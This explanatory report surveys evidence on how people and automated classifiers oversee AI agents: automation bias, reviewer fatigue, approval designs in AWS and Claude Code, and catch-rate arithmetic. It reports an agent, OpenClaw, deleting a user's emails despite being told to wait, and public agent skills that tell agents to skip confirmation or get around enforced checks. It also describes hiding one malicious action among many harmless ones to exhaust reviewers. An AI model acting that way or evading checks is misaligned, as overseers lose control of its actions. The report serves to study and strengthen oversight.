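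Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main effect. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, so they may have rated it partly to justify their choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version. The effect appeared larger among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the researchers advise caution because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap.

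### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the right answer was much harder to see. In an online experiment, people in the United States chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them White and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants had four minutes for each of four scenarios. The first scenario had no AI recommendations, and the other three had simulated ones with varying degrees of racial bias. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 participants and 1,526 scenarios.

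Because participants had to choose three people, a valid choice always favoured one group. For high-status jobs, they favoured White candidates 49 per cent of the time without AI. This rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended none. When the AI was moderately biased, it favoured White candidates for these jobs about 74 per cent of the time, and participants did so 75 per cent of the time.

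Even people who called the recommendations poor followed them to some extent. In the high-status scenarios where the AI recommended no White candidates, they were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI. Hiring experience did not significantly affect the results, although the participants were recruited online and were not a sample of professional recruiters.

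The experiment shows that the AI strongly influenced participants, but it doesn't measure error detection as the teacher study does. All four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't produce a worse interview list in any single scenario. The harm appeared only in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just four scenarios. A shop has the same problem if its agent refunds customers in some postcodes more readily than in others. A supervisor could correctly approve every refund and still miss the pattern, because finding it requires comparing many decisions.

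Professional knowledge does not reliably protect people from an AI's errors either. DHInsights, a digital-health news site, describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment as with it, but the doctors did not notice this from the results they saw. They appeared no better at detecting the AI's error than lay people in an earlier study. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a similar 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

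The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, by contrast, gave the AI's predictions too little weight. How much people defer to machines can vary with the task and the kind of error, so an organisation has to measure its reviewers on its own task rather than assume they defer too much or too little.

### The hardest task with the least practice

The teachers graded one exercise, and the résumé participants spent about 25 minutes on the whole study. Overseeing an automated system for months creates a further problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the system and take over when something unforeseen happens.

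Taking over from an automated system is harder than the routine work it replaced, and that routine work kept the operator's skills in practice. Someone who runs a plant all day learns how it behaves and notices when it behaves oddly. Once the plant runs itself, that knowledge fades, and new operators may never acquire it. More reliable automation gives operators less practice, so when it fails, they have to diagnose an unusual fault quickly using skills they have hardly exercised.

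In the shop, a supervisor who used to process 40 refunds a day knows what a normal refund looks like, but her successor may only have approved the agent's refunds. Rare errors are hard to catch even when a reviewer's sensitivity stays constant, and Bainbridge's argument implies that it also declines.

In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The overseer has to follow a plan with many steps, judge each approval as an expert would and remember what the agent has already done, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People respond by approving without paying close attention. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train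 the next model, a tired overseer's approvals reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review less likely.

The evidence that people lose skill when they oversee agents is still indirect. Much of what the paper cites concerns other activities, such as students relying on chatbots, people writing essays with a language model, and programmers reporting that they lose concentration. It is reasonable to infer that overseers lose skill in the same way, but showing this would require testing the same people on planted errors before and after months of overseeing agents.

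Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and they argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people will fail to learn it. They also doubt that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because explanations take effort to assess, can be wrong, and can increase trust without good reason.

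### What developers actually inspect

Software developers were among the first people to oversee agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them from July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly for professional work, and most had seven or more years of programming experience.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also broke large jobs into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, though a few glanced at its log and some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. When they noticed a mistake partway through, their attempts to correct the agent often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the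 request and start again.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had changed the code, by looking at the changed files, the test results and the agent's summary. How closely they looked depended on what the code was for. One read and approved every line because colleagues on a larger system relied on him to know exactly what it did. Others barely checked prototypes. Several found an agent's code harder to review than their own, because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Each correction also required another full review, because the agent might have changed something else.

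To cope with the volume, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This fails when the agent departs from the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some recognised that this is only as good as the tests, and in some cases the agent had written those too.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists or the names of functions. This can reveal an unnecessary function, but not a subtle mistake inside a necessary one.
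- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that he had not known a month earlier. He had "reviewed every line and they looked legit".

In signal detection terms, these shortcuts tend to lower sensitivity because they replace direct evidence about the code with something easier to read. Telling the Go developer to be stricter would not help much, since he had already read every line but lacked the knowledge to judge them. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes, and treating them as independent when they are not would repeat the radiologists' error.

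Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems right for a throwaway prototype. The interviews didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, because nobody planted or counted any. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. All 17 gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring. The same habits would be riskier with an agent that works unattended for hours.

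### What could improve review

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, most of them based on earlier research. They report no trial of their own, so the evidence comes mainly from other settings.

| Remedy | Example in the shop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records her own decision before seeing the agent's | Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report that such steps can reduce overreliance on AI advice, though users may dislike them |
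| Better-designed decisions | The agent presents a finished group of related refunds for review together | Design research, with no trial reported for people overseeing agents |
| Monitoring the reviewers | An alert appears when review times fall but approval rates stay the same | Based partly on studies of alert fatigue in medicine and of time pressure; some measures are new and untested |
| Training and practice | The supervisor regularly handles refunds without the agent | A short exercise before the résumé task gave only a suggestive result |
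| Breaks and rotation | Supervisors swap between reviewing and other work | Older research on monitoring automated systems |
| Separate roles | The reviewer gains nothing from approving a refund | Mainly an argument about incentives |

Breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors have an advantage over the other measures because they don't rely on the reviewer noticing that her judgement has slipped. Monitoring reviewers has drawbacks because it is a form of workplace surveillance and is easy to evade. For example, a supervisor who knows that the shop times her reviews can leave each refund open for thirty seconds without reading it.

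Of the commonly recommended improvements, giving reviewers better information has the clearest experimental support here, because the radiologists performed better with contextual information. But information is not always enough. In the teacher study, the teachers had everything they needed to work out the grade and still left much of the error uncorrected. Information seems to help most when it is new to the reviewer and she forms a view before seeing the machine's answer, although neither experiment tested that order.

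The evidence for training is thin. In the résumé experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures unconscious associations and resembles those used in workplace bias training. Their choices were about 13 per cent less in line with racial stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test also gave participants no practice at catching an AI's mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training that includes cases known to be wrong, which is closer to the actual task. The teacher study's team is developing a programme of this kind. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a member of the team, told Monash Business School that warning people that AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail.

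Giving people more time might help, but neither the teacher study nor the résumé experiment tested this. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so we can't tell whether eight minutes would have weakened the AI's influence. Extra time would not have helped the developer who didn't know Go, but it might help a supervisor who has ten seconds per refund.

Mitchell and colleagues take their idea of a suitable overseer from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The overseer must be competent, want to do the job well, and be rewarded for doing so. Darapaneni and colleagues add that she must know she may override the system, and that her career must not suffer if overriding it lowers her output. The teachers and résumé participants already had this freedom. They could reject the AI's suggestion without penalty, and it still influenced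 them, so permission to object is not enough. A supervisor whose bonus depends on refunds processed per hour has less freedom than they did. Neither study compared people who were penalized for objecting with people who were not, so the size of a penalty's effect is unknown.

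## How can the two be joined, and how much should go to a person?

Automatic reviewers miss some dangerous actions, and people can examine only so many before their attention goes. Most products therefore let software settle some cases and pass the rest to a person. They differ in what they show her, and in what happens when she doesn't answer or disagrees with the software. For the shop's refund agent, the main arrangements would work like this:

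| Arrangement | What the person sees | If nobody answers | If person and software disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A prompt for each refund and each email | The agent waits | The person decides, within fixed limits such as the refund cap |
| Approval of a plan | A list of steps, before any of them runs | The agent doesn't start | The person rejects or changes the plan, but the agent may later depart from it |
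| Escalation of risky actions | Only the cases that software flags | The action waits or, after a time limit, stays blocked | The person can overrule a flag, but never sees what the software wrongly allowed |
| Standing rules | A settings page, in advance | "Allow" and "never" rules still apply, and "ask" rules wait | The rule applies until the person changes it |
| Watching with power to interrupt | A live log and a stop button | The agent carries on | The agent stops if the button works, but completed actions stand |

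Products often combine several of these. Claude Code, for example, has plans, standing rules, an automatic reviewer and single approvals.

### A button or a form

Amazon Bedrock Agents, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) provides for building agents, offers two levels of human approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates both with an assistant that books employees' time off.

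At the simpler level, called user confirmation, the developer chooses which actions need the user's approval. Booking leave might need it, for example, while looking up a leave balance does not. Before booking leave, the agent sends the operation's name and the values it has filled in to the company's application, which shows them to the employee with "Confirm" and "Reject" buttons. If she rejects the operation, it doesn't run, according to AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*.

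The other level, return of control, hands the whole operation to the application, which can show it as a form. In the example, the employee notices that her leave would start on a Sunday and changes the date before submitting. The application then makes the booking itself. Developers have to build the form and switch on return of control for a group of actions at once.

A form is more useful than a button when the agent is nearly right. If a clerk sees that a refund is about to become store credit, she can correct that field in a form instead of rejecting the refund and explaining the task again. But her correction can bypass a check. In the AWS example, the agent compares a request for 3 days with a balance of 5 days before passing the request to the employee. If the employee then changes the 3 to 100, the agent doesn't check again, and only the booking system can reject the request. A shop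 that lets clerks edit refunds therefore needs to enforce its refund cap in the payment service.

Neither level specifies what happens if the employee closes the window. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of guidance for developers, leaves time limits to the company's application in both cases. For slower processes with separate reviewers, it recommends a time limit, because without one the agent can stall indefinitely. When the limit passes, the request goes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the software applies a safe default, usually blocking the action. Blocking is a sensible default for a refund, which can go out the next day, but it is less obviously safe when an agent has moved half of a set of records and needs approval to move the rest.

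AWS considers both levels best suited to cases where the application's user is also the approver, so they have the same weakness as letting the clerk check a refund she ordered herself.

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026 and added "Classic" to its name, but existing customers can still use it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, its successor, AgentCore, has an equivalent of return of control, in which the agent calls a specially defined tool and pauses until the customer's software returns a result.

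### Approving a plan

Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. It takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

That may well be true, but the gap between the two rates doesn't prove that people review plans better. People often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. A developer may want a smaller change, or may realise only on reading the plan that they explained the task badly. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't done anything yet.

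Most single requests are routine, as Anthropic acknowledges. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.5 per cent of commands. A reviewer who rejects 3 per cent might be catching every dangerous command and some harmless ones, or might be rejecting only harmless ones. Researchers can't tell which from the rejection rate alone. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single commands, they would have to plant similar faults in both and count how many faults reviewers caught in each.

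A plan lets the person read one connected proposal instead of dozens of fragments. A supervisor who sees "refund the order, email the customer, cancel the other open order" can object to the third step before it happens. However, a plan rarely contains every detail that matters. "Refund the order" doesn't show that an empty field will turn the refund into store credit. And nothing forces the agent to follow the approved plan unless software compares each later action with it.

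### Escalating only the risky actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks most actions without showing the user anything. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

These limits detect a stuck agent, but not dangerous actions that the classifier allowed, because only blocked actions count towards either limit. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent in March, and at that rate twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls. A session that reaches twenty is therefore more likely to involve an agent that keeps attempting something forbidden, or a task that the classifier keeps misclassifying. The user must then take over a difficult session that she may not have been following, which is the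 problem Bainbridge described in automated plants.

The person who approves actions may also be asleep. Anthropic mentions that Nuro, one of its customers, runs research agents overnight in auto mode. If one of them hits the limit at two in the morning, nobody is there to answer the approval prompt. Work would stop until morning if the agent waited, but carrying on without approval would defeat the purpose of the limit.

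When the user disagrees with a block, she can usually tell the agent to go ahead. For a "hard deny", such as a block on sending secrets outside the organisation, her approval is not enough, and she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. She keeps the final say over blocked actions, but she has no such chance to object when the classifier wrongly allows one.

AWS and Anthropic recommend different ways to decide which actions are risky. In its guidance on human review, AWS recommends fixed rules, because hostile text in a web page or document could cause a language model to rate a request as harmless. A model may suggest a rating, but ordinary software should check it. As a starting point, AWS suggests requiring no approval for reading and one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, for example from several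 reviewers or through a separate channel. Anthropic uses a model to judge risk, and withholds tool results from it to reduce the chance that hostile text will affect its ratings. Fixed rules are more predictable, but in the shop they would send every refund to a person, including thousands that need no review.

### Rules set in advance

Standing rules could reduce that load if people were willing to settle cases ahead of time, but most participants in Yan's user study were not. Before supervising a simulated day of 18 actions, each of the 35 participants set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and only 10 were "allow".

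The participants with rules answered an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 in a group that approved every action and 10.0 in a group where a model decided which actions to escalate. Five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, so five of the seven prompts saved did not come from decisions the participants had made. The rules group spent 129 seconds on supervision, including the time to set the rules, and the group that approved everything spent 142, a difference that could be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to grow over a longer period, since people set the rules only once. The rules also stopped less overreach than either alternative.

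Choosing "ask" was reasonable because the categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" suited both. Narrower rules are easier to commit to. A shop manager might hesitate to allow all refunds but happily allow refunds of up to 20 dollars to the original card. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it revocable. For high-risk actions, it recommends either ruling out standing approvals or requiring people to reconfirm them regularly.

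Claude Code users often grant much broader approvals. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. AWS advises against approving every future action of a type, because this removes human oversight from all of those actions.

### Watching, and a deleted inbox

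With the last arrangement, the agent proceeds by default, and the person has to notice a problem and stop the agent in time. This can be difficult, as the safety researcher in Yan's example found in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer at her home, to confirm before acting.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began removing messages anyway. She told it to stop from her phone, using different words each time, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut down the processes.

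OpenClaw had a working stop command. Other users told Yue that the software is hard-coded to abort the run when it receives the single word "stop". PC Gamer notes that her screenshots show "do not do that" and several variations on "stop", but never the word by itself. The longer messages apparently reached the model as ordinary text, which it could misread or fail to act on. The two kinds of message would look much the same to a frightened user. Anyone who relies on interrupting an agent should find out beforehand which button or command stops it regardless of what the model does, and test it.

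Accounts of the damage vary. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying the agent deleted the entire inbox. The agent's own message mentions hundreds of emails it had moved to the trash or archived. The story rests on Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer allows that it may not be real.

### Enforced and instructed checkpoints

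Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task fills the window, the software compresses the earlier material, which is called compaction, and can lose details. Yue believed it lost her instruction to wait. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which presumably never filled the window.

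Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces an exchange in which the agent gave a different account, saying that it remembered the rule and had violated it. This is weak evidence that it had remembered, because Yue's question had just restated the rule. It makes little difference whether the agent lost the instruction or disregarded it, because the requirement to confirm existed only as text that the model was supposed to follow, and no other software checked whether she had confirmed.

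An enforced checkpoint would have protected Yue's email even after the agent lost the instruction. The agent would still have tried to delete messages, but read-only permission would have blocked it, and a harness that held every deletion until she pressed a button would have let her stop it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a product of this kind. A company writes rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, and a gateway outside the agent's code checks each request against them before allowing it. Staff can write the rules in ordinary language, but the product converts them into a formal policy language, so a model doesn't have to remember them while it works.

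After the incident, OpenClaw wrote Yue's rule into a memory file. The file survives compaction, so the agent is less likely to lose the rule, but the rule is still an instruction.

Instructions written by other people can also override a user's. An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. People share skills widely, so a few lines in a popular one can affect many agents. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. They searched for phrases related to oversight, labelled 2,097 passages by hand, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

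About 88,000 skills, or one in 17, contained an instruction that loosened human oversight. The most common instructions were to use a setting that suppresses permission prompts, to proceed without confirmation, and to keep going without stopping. In the hand-labelled sample, 70 per cent of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally rather than only in a limited context such as automated testing. Loosening instructions were also more common where they could do more harm. Among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, those that ran shell code, installed packages or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing one.

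Sanko and Tian point out that a skill can remove an instructed checkpoint and guide the agent around an enforced one. A skill that includes the instruction "Publish without asking" may cancel a user's earlier request to be asked. A skill can't open a gateway that requires a person's approval, but it can instruct the agent to add a setting that skips a check. This works only if the agent can change the setting, so a shop should keep the setting that controls its refund approvals somewhere the agent's login can't reach.

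The figure of one in 17 is probably too low, because the classifier found only 61 per cent of the loosening instructions in a test on hand-labelled passages. Most of these instructions aren't malicious, and many let a routine job run without interruption. The study analysed text and did not run agents, so it doesn't show how often the instructions led an agent to skip a checkpoint.

Scanning skills before installing them helps only partly. Sanko and Tian tested two scanners that look for malicious skills. The better one found 46 per cent of the loosening instructions, and about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Checking the most popular skills by hand may be a better use of time, because 2.4 per cent of the skill families with loosening instructions accounted for half of all copies.

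Seventeen per cent of the skills contained at least one instruction that tightened oversight, such as one to wait for approval before deploying software. These instructions have the same weakness as Yue's.

### How many cases should go to a person?

Once software enforces escalation, the organisation has to choose how much to escalate. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a person decides every case a filter flags. The two filters below have the error rates Anthropic reported in March for its fast filter alone and for both stages together.

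| | Wide filter (8.5% false alarms, 6.6% misses) | Narrow filter (0.4% false alarms, 17% misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged, of 9,980 | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, of 20 | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Cases for the person | 867 | 57 |
| Share of those cases that are dangerous | 2% | 29% |
| Time needed at 30 seconds each | About 7 hours | About 28 minutes |

The wide filter seems safer because it flags two more dangerous actions. But those actions stop only if the person also rejects them:

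dangerous actions stopped = dangerous actions flagged × the person's catch rate

If she catches 80 per cent with either filter, she stops 14.9 dangerous actions with the wide one and 13.3 with the narrow one. If the wide filter's longer queue reduces her catch rate to 60 per cent, she stops only 11.2 with it. The wide filter does worse than the narrow one if the longer queue cuts her catch rate to less than 89 per cent (16.6 ÷ 18.7) of what it would be with the narrow filter, for example from 80 per cent to below 71.

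The break-even point is uncertain because Anthropic estimated the miss rates from only 52 cases. If the narrow filter missed 30 per cent, near the top of the range consistent with its result, the wide filter would remain better until the reviewer's catch rate fell by 25 per cent. If the narrow filter missed only 9 per cent, a fall of 3 per cent would erase the wide filter's advantage.

Her catch rate could easily fall by more than 11 per cent even if she never tired, because the best threshold for objecting depends on how common dangerous actions are. They make up 29 per cent of the short queue and 2 per cent of the long one. Suppose she has a d′ of 2.12, as in the earlier examples, and treats a miss as 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the best threshold for each queue, she would catch 98 per cent of the dangerous actions in the short queue and 74 per cent in the long one. She would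 stop about 16 dangerous actions with the narrow filter and 14 with the wide one. This assumes that she can tell good actions from bad equally well in both queues.

Tiredness and habit would widen the gap. When paid testers reviewed commands for Anthropic, the share who blocked a planted dangerous one fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

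The person in this set-up, like the second stage of auto mode's classifier, can only release actions that the filter flagged. If software blocked everything the wide filter flagged, it would stop all 18.7 dangerous actions. A shop that can tolerate 848 delayed refunds might do better to leave them blocked and review only those that customers complain about. A person can catch what a filter misses only by looking at some of the actions it allowed.

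### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the same trade-off with a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many cases the filter sends. The result comes from a simulation and not from a study of people. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C cases. After that, reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each case until it reaches 20 per cent:

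reliability at case n = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), for n above C

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, using risk scores from fixed rules and a language model. The software allowed actions below a cutoff score and escalated the others to the simulated reviewer. Turan varied the cutoff to see how many dangerous actions got through.

| Cases before the reviewer tires (C) | Share escalated at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
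|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two-thirds. Turan notes that this follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and weighted the worst misses 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. The simulation shows how much a given rate of tiring would matter, but not how quickly real reviewers tire.

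The two-thirds figure also doesn't apply to ordinary work. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 dangerous, whereas the example above has 20 dangerous actions in 10,000. If the reviewer with a capacity of 50 handled those 10,000 actions in one sitting, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through the queue, the narrow filter would lead to about 16 stops and the wide one to about 5.

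An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a reviewer capacity of 25, a policy that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the attack through 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A policy that escalated 26 per cent prevented the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, both policies let it through roughly 80 per cent of the time.

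Turan's formula doesn't account for rest, so it makes the long queue look worse than it needs to be. If a fresh reviewer took over after every 50 cases, nobody would tire, and the wide filter would again stop two more dangerous actions than the narrow one. The wide filter would need 18 reviewers, or one reviewer with 17 proper breaks, while the narrow filter needs two reviewers. The extra review can be expensive. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by a data company's executive, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Catching two more mistakes is unlikely to justify 16 more shifts of review for 60-dollar refunds, but it might for large transfers between banks.

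## Do the two together catch more than either alone?

Organisations with both an automatic reviewer and a human one usually expect each to catch what the other misses. This works only if the two miss different actions and an objection from either is enough to stop an action. In a test by Anthropic, people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that its software missed, and approved 800 that the software blocked.

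### When miss rates multiply

Suppose the shop's software and its supervisor each check every refund, and each misses 20 per cent of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, the supervisor is no more likely to miss a refund because the software missed it, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

share both miss = software's miss rate × person's miss rate on what the software missed

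The last term is often higher than the person's overall miss rate, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong refunds are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 5 per cent of those. Each misses 80 per cent of the other, harder 20 per cent. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, but together they now miss 13 per cent (0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8²), more than three times as many as before. This can happen even if the reviewers don't influence each other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) credits the explanation to a model by Eckhardt and Lee, and cites Knight and Leveson's finding that human teams working separately still made correlated mistakes.

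A second reviewer adds almost nothing when it misses nearly all the same errors as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is a risk when one language model reviews code written by another from the same family, because the two share training data and blind spots.

A person and a model should make fewer of the same errors, since they learn in different ways from different material. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested this by showing 136 lay people and four AI models authentic and AI-generated photographs of the kind a customer might send to prove that a kettle arrived broken. The models' errors were strongly correlated with one another but largely uncorrelated with people's, so a person would add more to one of these models than a second model would.

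Pairing reviewers who make different mistakes is not enough if neither can do the task. On images from one of the two hardest generators, the models detected an average of 5.9 per cent of the fakes, and people were right 48.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Someone who guesses can catch some fakes, but will reject genuine photographs at about the same rate.

### Who can stop an action

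The result also depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. If each has a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, and their errors are independent, the possible rules compare like this:

| Rule | Wrong refunds missed | Good refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either may block | 4% | 19% |
| Both must object | 36% | 1% |

Few shops would deliberately choose to block a refund only when both the software and the supervisor object, but this is what happens under escalation if the supervisor decides only the refunds that the software flags. For either one to be able to block a refund alone, the supervisor also has to look at refunds the software allowed, and the software's blocks have to stand even if she disagrees.

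A supervisor who reviews every refund and can reverse both the software's approvals and its denials makes every final decision. The pair therefore performs exactly as well as she does after seeing the software's advice.

### The test with 1,053 testers

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic compared people to auto mode, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

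People blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
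| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is barely more than the 89.0 per cent the classifier would have stopped on its own, and less than the 90.5 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

The shortfall of one percentage point is more serious than it sounds, because the classifier left only 116 commands for people to catch. The testers would have caught about 16 of them if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught six, or 5.2 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked. If the sessions were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one study in a hundred. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and a few hard ones shown to many testers could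 account for much of the overlap in misses.

If the testers and the classifier had both needed to object, they would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13.0 per cent. A real escalation system would probably do better, because its reviewers would know that the classifier had flagged the command, which the testers didn't, and would see far fewer prompts. The study can't show how much better, because the testers and the classifier judged the commands separately.

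As the previous section described, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 to about 5 per cent in long sessions, while the classifier's stayed flat. At 5 per cent, a reviewer would catch only about six of the classifier's 116 misses, even if the reviewer's misses were independent of the classifier's.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many users. The testers may also have done worse than they would at work, because they were not protecting their own code and probably knew less about the project than developers know about theirs. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

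The study doesn't give false alarm rates for the classifier or the testers. A classifier could reach 89 per cent by blocking a lot of harmless work, although Anthropic's earlier tests suggest that this one doesn't. Without the testers' rate, we can't tell whether they failed to recognise the dangerous commands or were reluctant to reject anything.

### Estimating what both missed

In ordinary work, an organisation would not know about the 110 commands that got past both reviewers. If the reviewers' errors were independent, it could estimate the number from the other three cells of the table:

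missed by both = caught only by the first × caught only by the second ÷ caught by both

For Anthropic's study this gives 800 × 6 ÷ 137, or about 35, less than a third of the real number. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that the formula gives a minimum when reviewers tend to find the same things. In its hypothetical example, three AI reviewers together find 120 conference papers that experts would accept. Each reviewer finds 30 that the others miss, each pair finds 6 that the third misses, and all three find the remaining 12. Among the papers the third reviewer missed, the first two each found 30 alone and both found another 6, so all three missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6, or 150, acceptable papers. Together they found at most 120 of 270, or 44 per cent.

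A shop should therefore be cautious if its supervisor and its software nearly always agree. Their agreement could mean that few errors get through, or that both miss the same errors.

### When people approve what a model escalates

Yan's user study tested a model and people in sequence, with the model escalating actions for a person to decide on. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

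One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had already decided which actions could run on their own and which needed the person's approval. The third group set standing rules in advance, as the previous section described.

| | Approve every action | Model escalates | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions that reached a person | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
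| Share of those that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

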